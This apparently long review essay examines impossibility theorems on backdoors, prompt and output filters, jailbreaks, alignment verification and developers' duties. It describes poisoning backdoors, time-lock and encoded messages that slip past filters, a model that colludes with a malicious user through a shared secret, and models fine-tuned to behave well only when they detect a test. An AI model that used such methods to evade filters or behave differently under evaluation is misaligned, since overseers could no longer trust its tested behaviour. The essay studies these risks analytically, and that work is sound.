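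A perfect record of training would show which data went into a model, but not whether any of it was malicious. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They recommend combining four defences: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model, and monitoring it in use in case the others fail. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will pay for the work. Because these obstacles are matters of engineering and money, the undetectability theorems don't excuse a developer for keeping no record of its training data.

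### Filters and disguised requests

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that run outside a model. A prompt filter reads each request and either passes it on or rejects it. Its designers can experiment with the model beforehand, but in use the filter must run much faster than the model and accept innocent prompts with high probability. The researchers prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

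The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can prepare quickly but that nobody can read without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel. A model that can do this computation can read the message, while a much faster filter can't detect that there is one.

Ball and colleagues construct the model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They note that a weakness that had looked equally artificial let someone steal more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Two variants of the theorem cover stronger filters that can run any efficient computation. In these variants, the model cooperates with the malicious user through a shared secret or a published key. Another result covers filters that can reword prompts as well as reject them.

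The main theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, so a developer that rejects such a filter because it would double the running costs is making a commercial decision. Ball and colleagues make a reasonable design argument against such a filter, separate from their proof. They say that it would itself need aligning, and that anyone who had a trustworthy one could use it in place of the untrusted model.

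Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters covers even filters that run for longer than the model. For every model, there exist a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. The proof constructs the standard, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem matters for harms that show only in their consequences. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

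Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, harmful inputs cannot be filtered without access to the model's internals. Their conclusion that such filtering is impossible in principle is too broad, because the theorem does not cover every model. But a developer that does not understand its own model's internals would struggle to prove that filtering is possible for that model.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, reach a similar conclusion about filters that classify text by its meaning, without making cryptographic assumptions. Their first argument applies Rice's theorem to outputs that describe programs, though they concede that it does not strictly hold for real computers, whose memory is limited. Their second argument covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its output in any reversible code the user specifies, and that a coded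 version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. For any harmless-looking text, some code turns a forbidden text into it. Without information about which codes the recipient knows, a filter must therefore treat every text as possibly forbidden, so the only consistent policies allow everything or nothing.

By this argument, a text must be rejected if it might conceal something harmful, however unlikely that is. A censor would likewise have to stop every postcard about the weather, because the sender and recipient may have agreed on a code. Glukhov and colleagues mention two practical limits to the argument: models do not always carry out such instructions accurately, and attackers usually don't know exactly which outputs a filter permits. More usefully, they point out that a filter that checks replies one at a time can miss harm that arises only when someone combines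 several harmless replies. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

Amer and colleagues explain that the second result is compatible with the finding that a perfect guard exists whenever outputs have a maximum length, because the two concern different policies. Their policy is a fixed list of forbidden strings, while in Glukhov and colleagues' version, whether a string is forbidden can depend on who receives it.

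Amer and colleagues also prove two results about guards for models that can produce any text. If no algorithm can decide which outputs a policy forbids, adding randomness to the guard does not help, because every randomised guard will be wrong at least half the time on some output. If a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no algorithm can read the code of an arbitrary guard and decide whether it blocks all of them. This holds even for simple policies such as a list of banned phrases. An auditor may still be able to verify a particular guard, just as programmers can verify particular programs despite Rice's theorem.

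### Behaviour that training suppresses but does not remove

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past this training. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a trained model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − α. Successful training makes α very small. They prove that if α is above zero and the components are sufficiently distinct, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad component.

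The reason is that a prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose that each sentence of some prompt is typically e^β times as probable under the bad component as under the good one. After k sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component are about

α/(1 − α) × e^(kβ).

If β is 1 and α is one in a million, the odds become even after about 14 sentences. If further training makes the behaviour a million times rarer, reducing α to one in a trillion, the prompt only has to double in length, to about 28 sentences.

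The theorem does not apply if training reduces α to zero by removing the behaviour, but testing can't easily establish that. If α were one in a million, there would be about a 37% chance that a million independent test replies all came from the good component. The theorem also requires that the two components remain distinct however long the text gets, and that the necessary prompt fit within the model's maximum input. If the prompt is too long, the theorem does not show that the model will misbehave.

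Wolf and colleagues extend the result, under somewhat stronger assumptions, to models that begin every conversation with a protective instruction. They also cover systems that generate several replies and select the best. In experiments with the LLaMA family of models, prompts built according to the theory caused misbehaviour. The theorem assumes that the model's weights stay fixed and does not cover a separate filter that can block replies, so it is an argument only against relying on training by itself.

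### How often, and at what cost?

Like the theorem about guards, most of these theorems prove that something exists, such as a backdoored model or a disguised prompt, but not how often it arises or how much effort it takes to find. How often a backdoor activates in ordinary use reveals little about its danger, because an undetectable backdoor has to be almost inactive on ordinary inputs, or the buyer would notice the loss of accuracy. The risk depends on how many trainers, employees or outsiders would plant one and what they would do with it, and no theorem can establish either.

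The filtering results differ in what they show about the effort an attack would take. In Ball and colleagues' proof, harmful prompts are easy to produce, but only for the model it constructs. Researchers would have to investigate separately whether a commercial model has a comparable weakness. Wolf and colleagues' proof is more informative about effort because it includes a method for building the prompt, but the prompt's length depends on α and β, which researchers have to estimate for each model. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about codes doesn't show how many users would try one or how often they would succeed.

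A developer that blames one of these theorems for a failure should therefore be able to show that the theorem covers that kind of failure. Time-lock puzzles do not explain why a filter passes a plainly worded request for something its policy forbids. If a simple change of wording defeats the filter, the likely cause is poor engineering or too little testing. Only measurements of a particular system can show how much effort an attacker needs to get past its safeguards.

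### If a cryptographic assumption fails

The theorems depend on unproven assumptions to different degrees.

| Result | Unproven hardness assumption |
|---|---|
| Backdoors hidden from queries | One-way functions exist |
| Backdoors hidden in the weights of one-layer networks | Lattice problems are hard, or planted groups are hard to find |
| Statistically hidden backdoors in some deep networks | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems for keeping others from exploiting it |
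| No efficient way to catch triggers in general circuits | Secure program scrambling and related tools exist |
| No fast prompt filter for some models | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| No efficient output filter for some models and standards of harm | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| No filter by meaning when recipients may know any code | None |
| No perfect guard for an undecidable policy | None |
| Prompts that bring out suppressed behaviour | None, but the model must be a suitable mixture |

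If one of these assumptions proved false, the proofs that rely on it would no longer hold. That alone would not provide a working detector, and another proof might reach the same conclusion from a different assumption. Researchers have already found an alternative assumption for time-lock puzzles. The original design depends on a calculation that a large quantum computer could shortcut, while newer puzzles use a lattice-related problem that researchers expect to resist quantum computers. Bogdanov and colleagues note that breaking the lattice assumptions behind their result would have sweeping consequences for computing, because new encryption standards also depend on them.

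*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard hardness assumptions with a proof that originally came from an internal Anthropic model. One assumption concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Both problems already had feasible algorithms, and the assumptions were only that the exponents in their running times could not be lowered. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest routes. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM change would save about 1% of the steps.

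The theorems about backdoors and filters do not assume that 3SUM or shortest paths is hard. The time-lock assumption also concerns exactly how long a feasible calculation takes, but for a different calculation. The refutation shows that experts can be wrong about hardness, which is a good reason to name the assumption whenever one cites a conditional theorem, but it is not evidence against the assumptions in the table.

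The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) gives even less information. The companies had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. This does not imply that lattice problems or time-lock puzzles have become easy.

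## Can anyone verify that an AI system is aligned?

Alignment is broader than the absence of backdoors or jailbreaks, because it concerns everything a system does. There are three obstacles to verifying it. People may not agree on what the system should do. Even if they agree, no general algorithm can check every possible system against that standard. And tests cover only finitely many inputs, so they can't prove how the system behaves on the rest.

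### Aligned with what?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) divides the problem of specification into three tasks: deciding whose intentions or values count, finding out what those people want and what an action will lead to, and keeping the answer up to date as views change, partly under the influence of AI itself. Even small cases involve contested choices. When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed bias from numerical representations of words, they had to judge for themselves which associations were harmful. They deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

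Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes. Suppose an AI system had done as its developers wished and invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused severe harm, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a standard based on consequences. He compares this to hindsight in negligence cases, where courts judge people by what they could have known at the time, and recommends fixing the target in advance.

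A developer can still write down a target and accept responsibility for meeting it. Großmann agrees that this is possible for narrow tasks, for example by restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. For broader systems, Gabriel and Keeling propose principles chosen by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. Verification is still possible without that agreement, but a certificate of alignment is worth little unless it names its standard, and it won't reassure people who reject that standard.

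*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that this obstacle is logically impossible to overcome. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour. Yao argues that teaching a rule requires examples that define it completely, which developers could produce only if they already had the list. But learning from examples is useful precisely because the examples can be incomplete. Yao also argues that safe policies have measure zero, so a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But developers do not pick policies at random, and members of a measure-zero set can be easy to find deliberately, as whole numbers are on the number line.

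### Deciding whether a program will do harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, split the containment of a machine far more intelligent than any human into two functions. Harm(R, D) determines whether program R will harm humans when its input is D, the state of the world. Control(R, D) blocks the program if it will harm humans and otherwise runs it. Their proof that no algorithm can compute Harm uses the standard reduction about opening a safe, except that the program ends by running a harmful routine instead of opening the safe.

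The step from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence is more contestable. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its possible inputs include every input such programs can take, and that its language contains an explicit operation that harms humans. But a machine could simulate any program and never perform the harmful operation afterward. Whether a particular machine will harm humans is undecidable only if it would do harm when its input led it to, and an aligned machine would not.

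Their definition of containment is also demanding. The control strategy must block the machine whenever it would do harm and otherwise let it act. Total isolation would contain the machine in the ordinary sense, but it does not meet this definition, and we would lose most of the machine's benefits. If harm were a single labelled operation, as in the proof, a monitor of the kind Amer and colleagues describe could prevent it. Real harm has no such label, but the problem there is specifying what counts as harm.

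Alfonseca and colleagues reach a milder practical conclusion than their paper's title suggests. No single algorithm solves every instance of the problem, so the best anyone can hope for is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. They note that people already run billions of programs without proof of safety because they are confident, for practical purposes, that these programs are not the troublesome cases. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

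Pérez-Acle applies similar reasoning to a gatekeeper that reviews programs written by AI agents. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. A machine must be able to check the evidence for every verdict in finite time. He considers three rules separately.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm compliance in every case? |
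|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program reads | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Some leaks cannot be confirmed because a stopped program can look just like a slow one. If one report has three entries and the other has two, the shorter report's third entry may still be coming. Similarly, a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer, and one customer getting an answer doesn't show the gatekeeper whether the next customer will.

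A longer rulebook does not remove the gap. A program could search the permissive rulebook for evidence of its own safety and open the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, the search fails and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe, but the rulebook does not certify it. Pérez-Acle proves that every such rulebook omits a safe program about as long as the rulebook itself.

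He says these proofs use classical ingredients, and their main idealisation is that programs have unlimited time and memory. If the rules apply only to a program's first T steps, an algorithm can decide all three, but for some programs any checker that is always right needs about T steps. He shows that a gatekeeper can still guarantee a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Other programs may or may not be on the list.

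### Systems that change themselves

Even a verified system might lose its alignment when it changes. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its successor. He asks whether a program and its successor either both have a given safety property or both lack it. Under his conditions, the answer depends only on what the program computes, and it differs between programs, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can answer the question for every program.

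That part of the argument is a standard reduction. The paper then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. This does not follow. In one of the paper's own examples, a program has the property if it answers every input, and the update deletes all its answers except the one to input 0. The general question is undecidable because no algorithm can identify all the programs that answer every input. But if a program is already known to answer every input, we know it will not keep the property, because the update always destroys it.

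The conclusion holds for some other update rules. For example, a harmless program might only print its successor's code, which the update then runs. Deciding whether the successor is safe is then the original undecidable problem.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only a system that has stopped changing, and is therefore no longer general, can have a lasting certificate. This assumes that general intelligence means the ability to run any computation and to modify oneself without restriction. But a system could keep changing and stay certified if it installed only updates that came with a machine-checked proof that the property still held. He counts such methods as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, which is fair.

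His argument against using a second AI as a supervisor has a similar gap. He reasons that an adequate supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. He models a weaker supervisor as one that sees only some of the system's responses. But a proof checker checks a proof about all inputs, and checking a proof can be much simpler than finding one.

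### How hard are real networks to check?

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

The computational part of the argument depends on the system's architecture. Feedforward networks pass numbers through a fixed series of layers. Checking them is NP-hard, so no method is both always right and always fast unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable. Agarwal notes that the language models in use have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, so only the hardness result applies to them. Großmann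 adds a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that checking even simple properties of one idealised type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so provably no method can do it both correctly and quickly in every case.

These are standard results about worst cases, so they don't show that any particular network is hard to check. The rest of Agarwal's argument, about evidence, relies on a more questionable model. For example, suppose a classifier receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds its only parameter, θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values. If a verifier tries no input in that range, it cannot tell them apart, so a sound verifier must reject both. Agarwal proves that for any n queries, some choice of alignment standard leaves aligned classifiers uncertified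 across at least 1/(2(n + 1)) of the range of θ.

But this bound allows someone to choose the standard after the verifier has chosen its queries. A verifier that knows the limit is 0.05 can separate these two classifiers with one query, at 0.05. More importantly, the proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by querying it. A verifier that can read θ needs no queries, so the theorem doesn't limit what someone can prove from a model's weights.

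Agarwal also ran a small experiment, training a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound verifier certified this property for up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for 64% or more. This was an engineering limit, because the verifier's estimates become looser as the region grows, and an exact solver could settle the question for a network this small. Agarwal describes exact solvers as practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers, but large language models are far larger.

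### What tests cannot settle

Most evidence about alignment comes from behavioural tests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that these tests usually measure what a system can do, but calling a system safe means claiming that nobody can make it do certain things. On this view, when a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the 0.1% of cases it failed are more informative than the score.

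Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines models that may respond to signs that they are in a test. The theorem has three assumptions:

- the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions;
- a model's behaviour may depend on clues about the test;
- two possible models behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere.

If the two models choose each action with the same probability throughout the test, they produce every possible transcript with the same probability, so no analysis of the transcripts can tell them apart. This proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption, so its relevance depends on whether such pairs exist among real models.

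Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees enough guardrails, and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava, passes every test. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently without that signal. Ordinary supervised training was enough. This shows that such models can exist, but not that developers produce them by accident. Großmann cites more direct evidence from Deckenbach and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks.

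Santos-Grueiro states that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result and that tests remain informative. A second result even suggests how to improve them:

V ≤ √(2 × I).

V is the largest difference between testing and real use in the probability of any type of action. I measures, in natural units of information, how much the model's input reveals about whether it is being tested or used. If I is 0.005, no type of action can be more than 10 percentage points more common in use than in testing. An evaluator can therefore reduce V by making tests resemble real use. Guarding against rare disasters this way is much harder, because limiting V to one in 10,000 requires I to be at most 0.000000005.

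### Building from proved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can verify every possible AI system, but respond that developers can choose which systems they build. A developer who starts with components proved to have a property, and combines them only in ways that preserve it, can build an unlimited variety of systems that are certain to have that property.

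Their main example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts. If the inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ of them. This makes alignment decidable but infeasible to check. A 1,000-bit input, or about 125 characters of plain text, has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

They therefore suggest filtering the output instead, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model or check its weights. A judge function takes each input and output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a default that the judge is known to accept. The final output always satisfies the judge, provided both the model and the judge halt.

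This guarantee makes the system somewhat less general. The judge takes extra computation, and the default output may be useless. Agents also run a model in a loop that may never end, so there may be no final output to judge. A counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps solves this, but it also cuts off tasks that need more steps. Melo and colleagues also propose rewarding the system less and less as time passes, so that continuing eventually stops being worthwhile. Unlike the counter, this works only if the system pursues the reward it was given, which is part of what a verifier would want to establish.

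Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. For a classifier that should output a probability, the judge only has to check that the number lies between 0 and 1. For a general assistant, it would have to recognise every harmful answer, so the developer would still have to specify what counts as harmful. They also acknowledge that making alignment decidable does not solve alignment.

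Gumbau Mezquita replies that even if every finite system can be checked individually, no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved this standard theorem in 1950. It matters for a system that might turn into any of them, but not for a developer who needs a certificate for one fixed product on known hardware and whose remaining problem is how much computation the check takes.

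### Neither solvable nor sufficient?

Building from proved parts works only for properties that are preserved when the parts are combined. Halting is preserved if the number of parts is finite, but Großmann argues that alignment in general is not. He cites experiments by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Teams of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. He also cites predictive policing, in which software sends more police to an area, they record more crime there, and the software then sends still more police. This can happen even when the records are accurate wherever police are present, so a judge that examined each decision separately might find nothing wrong.

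These examples support his claim that alignment is not sufficient for safety. They do not prove that perfectly aligned agents would form a harmful group, and he concedes that none of the studies of groups showed that the agents were perfectly aligned.

His claim that alignment is not solvable means only that no one can generally guarantee it across open-ended conditions of use. He accepts that the hardness results concern worst cases, that narrow and well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and that alignment research is valuable. He also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. It would give quantitative guarantees, but they would be only as good as the specification and the model of the world.

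He concludes that, in practice, society should not follow some campaigners for a halt to AI development in treating alignment as a problem to solve once and for all. This conclusion doesn't depend on the strongest reading of the theorems, because a system that fails once in a million uses would still fail 1,000 times in a billion.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The October 2026 project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem shows how much can be proved when the specification is precise. It used software libraries from a Google programme for fuzz testing, which feeds code unusual inputs to make it fail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each of 239 test programs, built from 123 libraries, exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 MB.

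There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all, but a proof can because it reasons from the code. No theorem ruled out these proofs. The main obstacle had been the cost of expert labour. Anthropic gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. For some of the libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

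The guarantees apply only to the specified test programs, not to every use of the libraries. They also apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so a fault in a real chip could still cause a crash.

Proofs of this kind do not yet cover a model's intentions. Software engineers can define a memory error exactly, by what a program reads and writes, but nobody has a comparable definition of honesty or goodwill in terms of a network's weights. People also divide the code they write into functions with recognisable purposes, so a proof can proceed part by part, whereas training produces billions of numbers without any such plan. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal parts do, but as Santos-Grueiro notes, it remains an open problem to show that a particular internal feature reflects robust alignment and not just good behaviour in tests.

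Someone could prove that the software that runs a language model never crashes. The proof would treat the weights as data, so it would hold equally for a model trained to help its users and one trained to deceive them. It may be more useful to verify the software that controls how a model uses its tools. A program that lets an agent read only certain files, or make payments only below a fixed limit, can be short and precisely specified. A proof that it enforces those limits would hold whatever the agent's goals were.

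## If a guarantee is impossible, what can still be owed?

The Latin maxim *ad impossibilia nemo tenetur* means that no one is bound to do the impossible. Philosophers call the moral version "ought implies can" and associate it with Immanuel Kant. If the principle is right, a developer has no duty to guarantee what a theorem rules out, but it may still have duties to reduce the risk, pay for any harm or keep the system off the market.

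### What "ought implies can" removes

In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) derives the principle in three steps. Someone with an obligation to do something has a reason to do it. She can have reasons only for her potential actions. An action is potential only if she has both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Vranas also tests rival views against absurd cases. For example, if people had to do whatever a god commanded, someone commanded to disprove the Pythagorean theorem would have a duty to do so, which he takes to be plainly false.

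Vranas defines "can" as having the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge, which helps to separate the three kinds of "cannot". If a theorem excludes an outcome, no developer has the ability to achieve it. If nobody has yet worked out how to achieve it, developers lack the ability only for now. Vranas ties each duty to a time, so not knowing the method stops being an excuse once the method is known. He also counts long courses of action as actions, so a developer that could have worked out the method before release has a poor excuse for not knowing it.

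On Vranas's definition, a person can do something even if it would be unreasonable to expect it of her, for example because she would die doing it. By the same definition, a developer can install a safeguard even if it is ruinously expensive. The developer may have no duty to install it, but to show that, it must argue about what is reasonable rather than what is possible.

The principle removes only the duty to do the impossible and leaves easier duties in place. Suppose a theorem shows that a model's error rate can't fall below 8%. The developer can't have a duty to reach 5% with that model, but it could have a duty to reduce the rate from 20% to 10%. It could also have a duty to compensate anyone harmed by the remaining errors, since that requires only money, even though preventing all harm may be impossible. Fire insurers similarly promise to pay for fire damage even though they can't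 prevent every fire.

Legal scholars disagree about whether legal duties must be possible to perform. Frederick Wilmot-Smith argued in 2023 that they need not be. One of his examples is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from the 1830s. A man put a hayrick at the edge of his land, it caught fire, and his neighbour's house burned down. He argued that he should not be liable for his lack of intelligence, but the court held him to the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence". Wilmot-Smith considers this standard easier to apply than one fitted to each person's abilities. *Legal Obligation and Ability* replies that an impossible duty gives no guidance to the person who has it, and that no one can coerce a person into doing the impossible. Courts could instead presume ordinary ability and let defendants rebut the presumption.

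This dispute matters when a developer is less competent than its rivals, but much less when a theorem rules out the guarantee, because even a perfectly prudent developer can't do what is mathematically impossible.

A requirement may also remain in force when no one can meet it. In *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* (Vranas, 2024), a company's tax return is due at 5 p.m., and its computer network crashes at 4:55. Vranas argues that the accountant may no longer have a duty to get the return filed on time, although it is still obligatory that someone file it. He also imagines a fire code that requires every building to have an emergency exit but doesn't make owners or builders responsible for providing one. A law against false statements by chatbots could have the same defect if it set a standard without specifying who must do what. *Interpreting Action with Norms* (Figueroa Rubio, 2024) approaches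 such cases by separating rules about what people should do (rules of conduct) from rules about when to hold them responsible (rules of imputation).

### Deploying is a choice

The main argument against using the theorems as an excuse is that they are conditional. They show that anyone who deploys a certain kind of system can't guarantee a certain property, but nobody has proved that a developer must deploy such a system.

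The theorem shows that a developer cannot both deploy the system and guarantee the property. The duty "if you deploy, guarantee the property" can therefore be fulfilled only by not deploying. Developers can do that, so the principle that "ought implies can" does not remove the duty. A law that made the guarantee a condition of deployment would amount to a ban. Developers could obey that ban, though there may be good reasons to oppose it.

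Developers could also deploy something narrower whose answers they can guarantee, such as the database with a calculator. Aguirre (2025) makes the same kind of argument on a much larger scale in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to prevent the creation of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and favours more limited "Tool AI" for medicine, science and education.

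Moral philosophers have long argued about people who make themselves unable to do their duty. Vranas opens his 2007 paper with a student who promised to hand in an essay by 9 a.m. but went to the cinema the night before. At 8:57 the student points out that he can't write an essay in three minutes, so by "ought implies can" he has no duty to hand one in. Vranas accepts this but denies that it excuses the student, who still had a duty the night before to avoid anything that would make him miss the deadline. He broke that duty by going out, and he deserves to fail the course.

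Bradley (2024) reaches a similar verdict in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* by distinguishing three uses of "ought". People may use it to express an ideal, and in that sense the student ought to hand in the essay whether he can or not. They may use it to give advice, and at 8:57 it would be pointless to advise him to meet the deadline. They may also use it to assign blame, in which case inability is an excuse unless the person is to blame for it, as the student is.

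Many people seem to share this last intuition. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, describe an experiment about Adams, who has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way. In the other he decides that he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants had to say whether, at 11:45, Adams still ought to meet his friend at noon. When the car had broken down, 68% denied it, but when he had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed, although he could not get there in time.

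Henne and colleagues conclude that "ought implies can" is not true by definition. Defenders of the principle can reply that the participants were really expressing blame. For developers, the result suggests that jurors and voters may have little sympathy for a company that made itself unable to meet an obligation.

The comparison with the student has a weakness, because the student had promised an essay and so already had a duty when he went out, whereas a developer may have promised nothing. Surgeons also choose work in which they can't guarantee the result, and nobody blames them for becoming surgeons. Choosing a situation in which a guarantee is impossible is wrong only if there was already a duty to stay out of it. The argument from chosen inability therefore doesn't show by itself that deployment is wrong, only that the developer has to defend the decision to deploy and can't cite the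 theorem instead.

The usual defence is that withholding a useful system also harms people. If a model would help doctors find cancers that they now miss, some patients will die because it was not released. This is a serious argument against delays as well as permanent bans. But it depends on evidence about benefits, which the impossibility theorems do not provide. It is weaker if a narrower product would bring most of the same benefits, as Aguirre expects of his tools. The people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed, so even when a release is justified overall, its victims can still have a fair claim to compensation.

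A company might add that its own restraint would achieve nothing because a rival would release a similar system. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman describes the race between frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company has an incentive to cut corners, even if all of them would prefer to put safety first. This competition reduces the good that one company can do by holding back, which is a strong argument for rules that bind all of them, but it does not make holding back impossible.

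### What to do after falling short

If a developer has released a system it ought not to have released, what it does next still matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines a contrary-to-duty obligation as an obligation about what ought to be the case if something wrong is true. Someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise, and someone who returns a library book late must pay a fine.

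Such duties are familiar, but they are surprisingly hard to express in formal logic. Roderick Chisholm was one of the first to address the problem, in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives his example in four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
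4. Jones doesn't go.

All four sentences could easily be true together. If O stands for "it ought to be that", g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the sentences become O(g), O(g → t), ¬g → O(¬t) and ¬g. In the standard logic of obligation, the first two imply O(t), that Jones ought to tell them, and the last two imply O(¬t), that he ought not to. The standard logic doesn't allow both, so the four sentences are contradictory in it even though they describe an ordinary situation.

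One solution separates ideal duties from actual ones. Ideally, Jones goes and says he is coming, but given that he isn't going, he shouldn't say he is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" seems to mean the same thing in both cases, and that the duties apply at different times. Jones ought to go and to say he is coming while he still can go, but once it is settled that he won't, he ought not to say it.

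Before release, an AI developer may have a duty to withhold a system whose dangerous behaviour it can't rule out. After release, it has duties to warn users, watch for harm and be ready to withdraw the system. These later duties don't give the developer permission to release the system, just as a library's late fines don't give a borrower the right to keep its books. But even when the release was wrong, what the developer does afterwards still matters.

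Whether the release was wrong also affects what the developer is responsible for. If the release was acceptable, warning and monitoring are ordinary duties, and a developer that carries them out properly has done what it owed. If the release was wrong, the same measures are contrary-to-duty obligations, and the developer remains responsible for the release even if it carries them out perfectly.

Vranas points out that when a duty ends without anyone having broken it, new duties can follow. A borrower who is robbed just before her loan is due can't repay it on time, but she must repay it as soon as she can. A borrower who gets an extension by agreeing in advance to pay a penalty owes that penalty even though she has done nothing wrong. Similarly, a developer could owe compensation for harm from a justified release without admitting fault.

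### Conduct and result

Civil-law systems such as France's also distinguish duties of conduct from duties of result. A doctor normally owes a patient careful treatment, not a cure, whereas a seller who has promised to deliver goods by Friday owes delivery. Longobardo (2019) notes in *L'obbligo di prevenzione del genocidio e la distinzione fra obblighi di condotta* that international courts use the distinction too.

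The best-known application of an obligation of conduct in international law is the case that Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia over genocide. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, members of the Bosnian Serb army committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide or been complicit in it. But the Genocide Convention also obliges states to prevent genocide, and the Court held that this is an obligation of conduct, which means a state must use all the means reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed.

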